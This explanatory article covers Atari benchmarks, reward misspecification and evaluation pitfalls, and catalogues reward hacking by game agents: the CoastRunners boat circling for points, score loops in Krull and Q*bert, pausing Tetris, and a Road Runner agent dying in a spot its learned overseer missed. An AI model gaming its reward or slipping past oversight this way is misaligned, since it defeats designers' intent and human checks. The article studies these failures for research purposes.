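# What arcade-game benchmarks taught and hid about reward misspecification

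## What are arcade-game benchmarks, and what is reward misspecification?

An arcade-game benchmark is a fixed collection of video games on which researchers train and compare learning agents, programs that improve at a task by trial and error. The best-known collection uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and measures success by each game's own score. Reward misspecification is a fault in such a measure that means an agent can score higher while doing worse at what the measure was meant to represent. Many of the early, often-repeated examples come from games, which is why discussions of AI safety still mention old video games.

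### Reinforcement learning in one game

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy craft, picks up swimmers, and has to surface before the air runs out. A person can learn this from the manual or by playing for a few minutes, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn without a manual. At each step it receives an *observation*, the picture on the screen, and picks an *action*, a joystick position with or without a press of the fire button. The game then advances and returns a *reward*, the points gained since the last step, which is usually zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

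Near and distant rewards do not count equally. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives the standard definition of the value of a policy π:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the agent's first action, r₁ the reward for its second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is. The sum in brackets is the *discounted return*, and the value is its average over all the ways a game might go. If γ is 0.99 and the agent acts 15 times a second, a rescue worth 100 points ten seconds from now is 150 steps away and counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22. That is slightly more than a shark worth 20 points right now. If the rescue is twelve seconds away, it counts for about 16, which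 is less than the shark.

Nothing in the formula mentions swimmers, or playing well. Whatever the designers want from the agent has to reach it through the rewards.

### How the Arcade Learning Environment turns a game into a reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software, known as ALE, that made Atari games a common testing ground. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator, which is a program that reproduces the console on a modern computer. The agent sends ALE one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button). Stella runs the game's code and produces the next screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The game-handling layer then reads the accumulated score from the running game and checks whether the game has ended. For most games, it gives the agent the change from the previous score as its reward.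 When the game ends, the *episode* ends too, and a reset starts a new one.

Somebody writes a short reward function and a short termination function for each game, and the agent then interacts with every game through the same interface. A researcher can run one program on dozens of games without changing its code. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the console's speed, so an agent can play far longer than any person would.

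Researchers often modify this basic setup. A single screen does not show which way a missile is travelling, so they usually give the agent the last four screens together. They also commonly clip each reward to lie between −1 and 1. Like discounting, clipping makes what the agent learns to maximize differ from the reported score. The console is also deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent could in principle score well by replaying a memorized sequence without using the screen. Researchers have countered this by starting each episode after a random number of idle steps, and later with *sticky actions*, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action, which disrupts memorized sequences.

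Bellemare and colleagues chose old commercial games over purpose-made tasks because they wanted test domains that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble settings an agent might face in practice, and created by an independent party "to be free of experimenter's bias." A researcher who designs both the learning method and the test can unintentionally build a test that suits the method, whereas the makers of a game like Seaquest had no learning method to favour.

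The same independence had a drawback that the 2012 paper did not discuss at length. Game designers around 1980 chose point values to keep people playing. Those people had seen the box and knew roughly what a submarine captain does, so the score did not have to convey the whole purpose of the game. Once the game-handling layer makes the score the only reward, the score does have to convey it, and nobody had checked whether it could.

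### From Atari to ARC-AGI-3

The first agents on ALE performed modestly. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, drawn at random from a list of 123. In 40 of the 55 games, their learning agents, which relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen, beat simple baselines such as always pressing the same button.

Deep Q-networks (DQN), introduced by Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, use a neural network that takes in the screen and estimates, for each action, the discounted return that will follow from taking it. After each step, the training procedure compares the estimate for the chosen action with one that uses the reward just received, plus γ times the network's highest estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the network to narrow the difference. Over millions of steps, credit for points spreads backwards from the moment of scoring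 to the moves that led there. The procedure strengthens any such move, whether or not a human player would recognize it as part of the game.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the results. In 2013 DQN outscored an expert human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, and fell far short on Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The later and larger version exceeded human-level play in 29 of 49 games. That version, published in 2015, also set the customary length of training at 200 million frames, which comes to about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. (Castro's paper has 38 hours, evidently a slip.)

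Because games score points on different scales, researchers adopted the *human-normalized score* to compare them. It sets random play at 0 and a chosen human reference at 100%. In 2020 Badia and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reported that their agent, Agent57, had passed 100% on all 57 games in the standard set.

By then, other researchers had begun to address a weakness in how people used ALE. In the 2012 paper, some games were held back from the researchers while they tuned their methods, but an agent still trained on each game before being tested on it, so an agent that learned Breakout was tested on the same Breakout. *Procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed, lets researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has never seen. OpenAI released CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game, in 2018 and the sixteen-game Procgen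 suite a year later. The NetHack Learning Environment followed in 2020. *DSLE* (2026), a paper on a learning environment for the game Dark Souls, describes NetHack as combining freshly generated runs with a horizon of tens of thousands of steps.

*JAXtari* (2026) ranks ALE first among reinforcement learning benchmarks in use, but calls it "far from being solved" because agents with superhuman aggregate scores remain brittle. It rewrites the Atari games in modern code because the original cartridges are closed binaries, which researchers cannot easily alter to find out what an agent has learned. Castro also argues that ALE still works well for studying how and why learning methods behave as they do, although many people regard it as saturated, and it may be as a contest for higher scores.

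Researchers now also test general-purpose models on the same games. *AtariBench* (2026) uses ALE to run vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 Atari games. The emulator pauses while the model chooses its move, because the model would otherwise respond too slowly. In Assault, for example, an enemy shot can reach the player in about two tenths of a second. The score is used here to grade a finished model, whereas DQN was trained to increase it. A badly chosen score can therefore mislead people reading the test results, but it can affect the model's behaviour only if someone later trains the model to increase it.

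ARC-AGI-3, the interactive game test that drew the most attention in 2026, has no visible score. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning benchmarks, launched it in March. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Scoring rewards completing levels and using few actions compared with people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar environments, later levels count for more, and the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and withholds another 110 for official evaluation and competition.

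Atari researchers inherited their games' scoring, but the ARC-AGI-3 team wrote its own and tested it for loopholes. The team ran automated players that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and required that they fail every level beyond the introductory one. The paper describes part of this testing as a check against "trivial or degenerate reward paths." Random play can find loopholes that a player could reach by luck, but it is much less likely to find those that take planning to exploit.

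Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to 100% within nine months. At launch, frontier systems scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves, and that it needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. In the December results reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with that kind of harness and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under standard conditions at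 81.2%. A fourth version of the test is due in early 2027.

Current models can often work out the goal of an unfamiliar game without being told, which an Atari agent of 2015 could not do. But a system that can infer the intended objective might still not pursue it if it is rewarded for something else.

### Three failures that look alike

The *intended objective* is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the measurable quantity that training increases instead. People often say that an agent "gamed the reward" when it disappoints its designers, and they use the phrase for at least three different faults.

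**Reward misspecification** is a fault in the reward itself. A case appeared in ALE's first experiments, where Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing was the best policy they tried in Tennis and Double Dunk. A player who competes and loses collects negative reward, whereas a player who never serves in Tennis stays at zero for as long as the game runs. An agent that loses badly can therefore raise its reward by refusing to play. An option added to ALE cuts an episode off after a set number of frames, which guarantees that the match ends, but zero is still better than losing. The case is mild because an agent good enough to win would earn more by playing. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high proxy reward by exploiting such a fault. Its most famous example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled for points instead of finishing the course.

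In **shortcut learning**, the reward is sound, but the agent earns it by relying on a cue that has little to do with the task. The two earlier ARC-AGI tests gave credit for correct answers to puzzles that a solver was supposed to work out from a handful of examples, which is what the designers wanted to reward. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training included a great deal of ARC material. This is evidence of familiarity but doesn't prove a shortcut, because knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. But a model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles may recognize the type where a newcomer would have to reason, and both would get the same score for a correct answer.

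**Goal misgeneralization** also begins with a correct reward. The agent learns to be competent and stays competent in new conditions, but it pursues a different goal. For example, a version of Seaquest might reward the agent only for bringing swimmers to a rescue boat, which floats directly overhead in every training level. "Take the swimmer to the boat" and "take the swimmer straight up" would then earn the same reward in training. If the boat is moved to the far side of the screen, an agent that learned the second rule will still dodge sharks and surface skillfully, but it will wait where there is no boat. Agents trained on CoinRun later showed this failure in practice.

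These faults need different repairs. Tennis needs a reward that penalizes refusing to play. The imaginary submarine's reward was already right, so changing it wouldn't help; the agent needs training levels in which the boat moves around. The puzzle-solver needs unfamiliar puzzles, at least so that its developers can find out what it can do. The last two faults, which can occur even when the reward is right, also overlap, since "straight up" is itself a kind of shortcut. Goal misgeneralization is distinct in that the agent keeps its skill when conditions change, whereas an agent that has lost its cue will often just play badly.

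Atari games are harder to sort than these examples suggest, because nobody wrote down the intended objective. Bellemare and colleagues state that "the agent's goal in all games is to maximize its score." On a literal reading, an agent that piles up points by any means is playing perfectly, and the do-nothing tennis player is better than one that tries and loses. Calling the score misspecified assumes that it stood in for something else. That could be skill at the game as its players understood it, the general competence that the 2012 paper named as its long-term goal, or the useful real-world methods that Castro says most of the field is after. The same play can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another, so anyone who accuses an agent of reward hacking has to say which objective they have in mind.

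## How far is a reported Atari score from good play?

A reported Atari score is several steps removed from good play. The game's designer used points as a stand-in for good play, and the training procedure alters those points before the agent learns from them. Researchers then report the unaltered points, rescale them against a human player's score and pool the results over dozens of games. Some go on to call the agent "superhuman" or "general". Each step has a practical reason, but any of them can change which behaviour ranks highest.

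### From points to training reward

Even before researchers modify it, an Atari game's score can leave out parts of good play. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container scores immediately, while collecting it lets the plane fly for longer. People understand what fuel is for, but Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that general-purpose agents do not work this out and so die quickly. A longer flight earns more points in the end, but the score gives the agent little help in learning to collect fuel. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warn that score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", because in some other games an agent can maximize it by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

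Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 widens the gap between a reported score and good play. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because settings that suit one scale tend to fail on the other. But in most games the unclipped rewards lie outside that range, so the agent ends up maximizing how often it scores instead of how much, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent receives the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a dot.

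In Bowling, the agent that Toromanoff and colleagues describe learned to avoid strikes and spares because doing so earned it more training reward. Clipping cuts the one large reward for a run of strikes to 1, but it doesn't change the many small rewards for knocking the pins over one by one.

Researchers put up with reward clipping because the alternative was often worse. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a baseline agent that reached about 60% of the human reference in the median game with clipped rewards, and close to 0% without clipping. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) remarks that counting rewards regardless of size "happens to be well-aligned with the design of many Atari games", which may not hold for other environments. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later large agents, including Agent57,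 compress big values instead of clipping them, so a large reward still counts for more than a small one. But every library in Castro's comparison still clips by default.

Discounting creates a second gap, because the agent trains on discounted rewards and researchers report undiscounted ones. Castro asks researchers to state both the γ they trained with and the γ they scored with, which for Atari is normally 1. Training on the reported quantity often works worse, however, so a proxy can be the better thing to train on even for someone who cares only about the target. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a corridor of nine positions in which the agent should always walk right. Agents learned well with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 and did worse with values closer to 1, although 1 would match the real objective.

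Many Atari games give the player several lives. Mnih and colleagues ended each training episode at the first lost life but tested the agent on whole games. No reward follows the end of an episode, so under this setting the agent learns to treat a lost life as the loss of all future reward. If the episode continues, a lost life reduces future reward much less. Machado and colleagues advise against the setting because it relies on game-specific information and can lower scores.

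Two researchers can run the same algorithm with default settings and unknowingly train for different objectives, because software libraries differ on when an episode ends. Castro lists the defaults of four widely used libraries. Gymnasium and Dopamine end the episode when the game is over, whereas Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end it when the agent loses a life. When Castro trained DQN both ways, this option alone had a large effect on performance.

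Toromanoff and colleagues tested the combined effect of several such settings. They retrained Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements, using sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives. In the median game, the original Rainbow had covered 4.20% of the distance from random play to the human world record, while the retrained one covered 2.61%. That drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same settings, so a change of protocol could hide much of the improvement from DQN to Rainbow or be mistaken for it.

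### The time limit, and a worked example

An Atari episode also ends when the researcher's time limit runs out. The default in ALE is 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while Machado and colleagues used 18,000 frames, or five minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much under the longer limit. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) explains that in Demon Attack the limit changes which skill the game tests, because a short limit pushes the agent to take risks and score quickly, while a long one makes staying alive more important.

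The time limit alone can change which strategy scores higher in a game. Suppose an agent can repeat a loop indefinitely for 10 points every 10 steps, or finish the level at step 200 for 5,000 points, which ends the game. At the usual four frames per action, the five-minute limit allows 4,500 steps and the 30-minute limit allows 27,000. Looping therefore scores 4,500 points under the short limit and 27,000 under the long one, while finishing scores 5,000 under both.

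Now suppose that the agent trains on clipped rewards with γ = 0.99. Clipping turns each 10-point payment into 1, and it turns the 5,000-point finish into 1 as well. The two policies are then worth

$$V_{\text{loop}} \approx 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + \cdots = \frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 9.5$$

$$V_{\text{finish}} \approx 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

The loop is worth about 70 times as much under either limit, because rewards thousands of steps away add almost nothing to the sum. An agent that learned perfectly from this reward would loop, and in a five-minute test it would lose to one that finished the level.

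| What counts | Step limit | Loop | Finish | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | Finish |
| Raw score | 27,000 | 27,000 | 5,000 | Loop |
| Discounted only | Either | about 95 | about 670 | Finish |
| Clipped only | 4,500 | 450 | 1 | Loop |
| Clipped only | 27,000 | 2,700 | 1 | Loop |
| Clipped and discounted | Either | about 9.5 | about 0.13 | Loop |

With discounting alone, finishing would still be worth more than looping. Clipping reverses this in the example because it erases the difference between 10 points and 5,000. If the finish came at step 600, its 5,000 points would be discounted to only about 12, and the loop would be worth more even without clipping.

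The comparison covers only two policies. An agent could get a higher raw score than either by looping until 200 steps remained and then finishing, which would earn 9,300 points under the short limit. It would need to know how much time was left, though, and a standard agent sees only the last few screens. The example shows that the point values alone don't determine which behavior the agent has reason to learn. The time limit and the preprocessing are also part of the specification, so someone who wants the level finished has to check all three.

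Researchers disagree about the right limit on episode length. Toromanoff and colleagues would effectively remove it by raising it to 100 hours, but would also stop an episode after five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule handles Battle Zone, where an emulator bug can leave the game running forever with nothing to score, but it would never stop the loop in the example, which gives a reward every 10 steps. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because an agent in Kangaroo can circle endlessly. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still uses 30 minutes.

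Occasionally the reported score is wrong. When the score in Asterix reaches a million, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million and the total drops back to zero. Toromanoff and colleagues had an agent that played almost perfectly, but its final score looked like a random number between zero and a million, so a weaker agent could have ranked above it.

### Who is the human in "superhuman"?

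The human-normalized score is a simple ratio:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists random and human reference scores for 26 games. In Breakout these are 1.7 and 30.5, so an agent that scores 400 beats random play by 398.3 points, about 1,383% of the human's 28.8-point margin. In Pong they are −20.7 and 14.6, and the maximum score is 21, so a perfect agent gets 118%. The mean of the two percentages is about 750%, and nearly all of it comes from Breakout.

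The median avoids this, but it is insensitive to scores on the best and worst games, and Fan argues that researchers can raise it by tuning for games near the middle. Badia and colleagues wanted to emphasize the games in which agents did badly, so they capped each game's score at 100%. Agent57 leads on that measure. In the figures that Aitchison and colleagues collected, its uncapped median is 1,975%, second to the 2,041% of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of the game.

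The human score that counts as 100% comes from a games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed, as Castro notes, but papers disagree on what that tester scored. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, gives 15,693 for Ms. Pac-Man and 20,182 for Seaquest. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives 6,951.6 and 42,054.7 for the same games. Both cite the 2015 DQN paper as their source. An agent that scored 15,693 in Ms. Pac-Man would be at 100% by the first set of values and at about 232% by the second.

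The best human players have scored far more than the tester. Toromanoff and colleagues found world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for the original Rainbow. They then rebuilt the scale with the record at 100%. With no time limit, their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in four games, but it beat none with a five-minute limit.

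Fan extended the list of records to all 57 games in the standard set and counted at least 35 that leading agents had not broken by 2021. Fan also objects to how much agents practice. Agent57 trained on about 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play, which is longer than Atari games had existed.

These critics are right that beating one tester does not justify the word "superhuman". But the record is a harsh standard, because it is the best single game anyone has registered, often after hours of play, whereas the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. Both the tester's score and the record are measured in points, so comparing an agent with either would not reveal that it broke a record by going round in circles.

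The word "general" usually describes the learning method, because most researchers train a separate agent for each game. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* was an early exception. Its single agent learned all 57 games and reached a median human-normalized score of 110% with clipped rewards and 101% without. Vision-language models are more general because they don't need training on each game, but they usually play these games worse than specialized agents do. In *AtariBench*, which tested 30 seconds of play, agents trained for one game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible.

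### Choosing the games and the baseline

A pooled score depends on which games are included. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the suite and found that the ranking could change dramatically between subsets. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports that in 15 of the 57 games, the agents' ranking differs significantly from their ranking over the whole suite. Anyone who picks a handful of games can therefore influence the result, even unintentionally.

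Most people who test on only a handful of games do so to save money. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games costs between about $10,700 and $35,800 in rented computing, and a run of Agent57 up to $110,000. To find a cheaper test, they gathered published results for 62 algorithms and searched every set of five games for the one that best predicted the 57-game median. Predictions from the best set, Atari-5, are within about 10% of the median. Predictions from the seven games in the first DQN paper are off by about 39%, which is worse than predictions from the best single game. Atari-5 is much worse at predicting results on games where rewards are hard to find, and because it was chosen to predict the median, it shares the median's limitations.

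Repeated use of the same games also leads to *leaderboard overfitting*, where methods get better at the benchmark without getting better at what it is meant to measure. Bellemare and colleagues held some games out of tuning. Machado and colleagues found that later researchers did this inconsistently, and that some tuned their settings on the whole suite or even on each game separately. Castro says that holding games out has since become less common.

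Hessel and colleagues tested how much of an agent's success depended on settings chosen for Atari. They replaced the hand-picked clipping, discount, action repeat and screen processing with components that adjust themselves during training. The adaptive agent stayed competitive on the Atari games. They then ran both the adaptive and the standard agent, without further tuning, on 28 simulated control tasks, and the adaptive agent did better on many of them. The standard settings evidently included some knowledge of Atari that didn't help elsewhere.

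The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of games. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which learns a model of a game and practises inside it. With 100,000 real interactions, or just under two hours of play, it appeared to learn far more efficiently than Rainbow. Kielak noticed that SimPLe also trained far more on each real step, with 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones. Rainbow normally updates its network once every four steps, so Kielak raised this to eight updates per step, made a few related adjustments, and ran Rainbow on the same 26 games.

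The retuned Rainbow and SimPLe each scored higher in 13 of the 26 games. In Freeway, where SimPLe's advantage had looked largest, the retuned Rainbow scored 25, SimPLe 16.7, and the Rainbow baseline that SimPLe had originally beaten 0.1. The retuned Rainbow trained in less than a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. Most of the reported gain in efficiency had come from extra updates that the baseline never received, though a learned model may still be useful.

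The best method after long training may not be the best after short training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) compares several descendants of DQN at 100,000 interactions and at up to 200 million frames, and finds that the rankings differ. A researcher who chooses baselines for a short test because they did best after long training can therefore beat them without beating the strongest methods for short training.

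### The case for a shared score

Much of this criticism was possible only because everyone used the same games. Kielak could rerun a rival's baseline on the same 26 titles, and Aitchison and colleagues could compare 62 algorithms without retraining any of them. The score is a crude common measure, but outsiders can check it. Inflated claims would have been much harder to catch if each laboratory had used its own tasks and its own definition of good play.

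Castro defends the suite as a tool for understanding, partly because reviewers know the games, the games differ widely, and researchers have extended the software with new difficulty levels and continuous joystick control. Hessel and colleagues' experiment is a fair example of that use, since they learned something about clipping and discounting that they would not have learned from a higher score.

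Castro's argument is weaker where it says that environments should ideally come from people outside reinforcement learning, to avoid faulty reward functions and reward hacking. The work Castro cites on faulty rewards is about the boat in CoastRunners, a game that no reinforcement learning researcher designed.

Castro's most practical advice is to rely less on pooled scores and analyse results game by game. That would help with misspecified rewards as well as with rankings. If an agent learns to go in circles to collect points in one game out of 57, the median will barely move, so someone has to look at that game to notice the problem.

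## What loopholes did agents find in game scores?

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers described several game-playing programs that scored well without playing as intended. In some cases, the score left out the aim of the game. In others, the program exploited a bug or used a legal tactic that nobody had foreseen. The cause matters because a better reward would fix only some of these cases.

Several of the programs were evolved rather than trained with reinforcement learning. An evolutionary method tests many slightly different players on whole games, keeps the highest scorers, and varies them again. It compares players by their final scores and needs no discount factor, so late points from a slow, repetitive strategy count in full.

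### Scores that leave out the aim

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for moving around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally.

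The researchers had included CoastRunners in an internal test of racing games because they assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, but it was a bad measure of racing. Their post omits the learning algorithm, the raw scores, and whether the human players were racing or collecting points. If the players were racing, the 20% margin compares two different activities, and a person who wanted only points might have circled in the lagoon too.

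An earlier program went wrong with an objective it had derived itself. Murphy (2013) presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but said the work was real. The program plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console from the 1980s. It uses a short recording of a person playing to find locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where values tend to rise. These might hold the score, the level number or Mario's position. The program then tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator and keeps those that raise these values. It searches for good moves as it plays and does not train a policy.

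In Tetris this program stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Murphy suspects that it hurried because placing a piece earns a few points immediately. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused. It could do this because the inputs it had copied from the human recording included the Start button. Murphy notes that in another game, Bubble Bobble, some values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause, which may explain why the program paused Tetris. An ALE agent's 18 actions don't include pausing, but the Atari player that wouldn't serve in Tennis avoided losing in much the same way.

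Other programs kept playing and found a *score loop*, a sequence they could repeat indefinitely for points without getting further in the game. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) tested four evolutionary methods on 61 Atari games. For each game, each method evolved 150 generations of 100 neural networks, and networks that scored higher in a single game were more likely to produce offspring. The paper reported endless score loops in three games: Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. The scores stayed finite only because every game stopped after 50,000 frames, or a little under 14 minutes.

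Krull has the clearest loop. A page of videos from the University of Texas at Austin shows the player earning an extra life by surviving a scene called the Widow of the Web, then losing it while crossing a desert, which returns the player to the web to earn another. Hausknecht and colleagues think this is probably a design flaw, because most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that get further apart. The method that found the loop scored 23,890 points. The better of two planning programs, which chose moves by simulating possible futures, scored 5,037, apparently because the loop spans several screens and the planners could not look that far ahead.

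The Gopher loop is harder to call a loophole, because the player guards its last carrot by reacting quickly and hitting the gopher with a shovel, which is how people are meant to play. The loop is unusual because it can go on forever. It did not score especially well either, since the method that found it reached at most 6,252, while planning reached 20,560. Loops turned up in three of 61 games, a useful count because collections of striking cases rarely include the number of games that produced none.

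Extra lives also sustained a loop in Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops between platforms, chased by enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the method made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network with 1.7 million parameters, played one game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. One resulting agent collected some points and then stopped advancing through the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life with each jump, but killing the enemy earned it enough points for a new one.

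This loop depended on a choice by the researchers as well as on the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a lost life so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. If they had ended training episodes at the first death, as Mnih and colleagues did with DQN, the agent would have gained nothing by jumping.

### When the agent is stuck, not the score

In Road Runner, too, agents scored more by dying on purpose. The player earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking out the pursuing Coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that earlier researchers had reported. By dying at a precise moment, the agent can repeat part of Level 1. It scores more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

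The score is less clearly at fault here. Saunders and colleagues call the strategy a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it lower the score although a very different strategy would do better. They say a human player would never get stuck in it. An agent that explored better could learn Level 2 and drop the habit without any change to the reward. The boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, already scores more by circling than it could by finishing the course normally. Better training might make it circle more efficiently, but the reward would still favor circling over racing.

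People sometimes mistake weak play for reward hacking. In Seaquest, most of the evolved players in *Back to Basics* dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon ran out of air. This strategy scored far more than random play and was easy to find, so evolution settled on it. Surfacing for air would have scored more, so these agents were playing badly rather than exploiting a loophole in the score.

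Road Runner also shows how an agent can get around an attempt to close a loophole. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether human oversight could completely prevent certain accidents, which they defined in this game as losing a life on Level 1. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and blocked any move about to cause an accident. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking.

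In an early version, the agent rarely died until it had played for about 16 million frames. Then it learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The blocking network presumably missed the danger because that position looked so different from the others. The agent now died about 0.002 times per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the rate to 0.0001. They had blocked the usual way of dying, but dying still earned points, so the agent was rewarded for any variant the network missed.

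### Bugs, and the line between gaming and tampering

A second Q\*bert agent in *Back to Basics* completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the agent quickly gained points, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and do not know why it happens.

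The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. The researchers trained three agents on Q\*bert for five hours each and tested each one in 30 games that began with different numbers of idle steps. The best agent averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, and 22 of its 30 games ended with a low score. Those figures are consistent with eight games of nearly a million points each and 22 of a few thousand, so the average is probably far from the score of any single game. The other two agents averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Reporting only the million-point scores could hide the fact that the method found the exploit in just one of three runs and that the resulting agent could use it only about a quarter of the time.

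The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who keeps a public list of such cases, separates reward gaming from reward tampering. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits the designers' choice of the wrong reward function. In *reward tampering*, the agent exploits a mistake in how the function was implemented, or the function's place inside the environment, where the agent can affect it. Krakovna counts the boat race as gaming and the blinking platforms in Q\*bert as tampering.

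Whether Krakovna's label fits Q\*bert depends on what "the reward function" includes. If it includes only the software that turns score changes into rewards, the label doesn't fit. As far as anyone has reported, that software worked correctly, since the score did go up and the agent received the difference. On this reading, the fault was in the design, because the researchers had chosen to reward a number produced by buggy code. If the reward function also includes the game's own rules for awarding points, the label fits, because the game's programmers evidently meant one thing and wrote another.

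The repair supports Krakovna's answer, because a programmer could fix the blinking platforms by patching the game without changing its scoring rules. No patch would help with CoastRunners, which worked as its programmers intended. But tampering often has a stronger meaning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as corrupting the process that generates the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the signal. The Q\*bert report doesn't show the agent doing that. The agent pressed joystick buttons, and the game responded strangely. Krakovna also noted that none of the cases then on the list involved an agent taking control of the channel that delivers its reward.

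The Q\*bert case is therefore best described as an exploited bug in the environment, which counts as tampering only in the broad sense. Skalse and colleagues doubt that tampering can be sharply distinguished from flawed reward design. In principle, a reward function could penalize any tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment, so if such tampering succeeded, the reward function would also have been badly designed.

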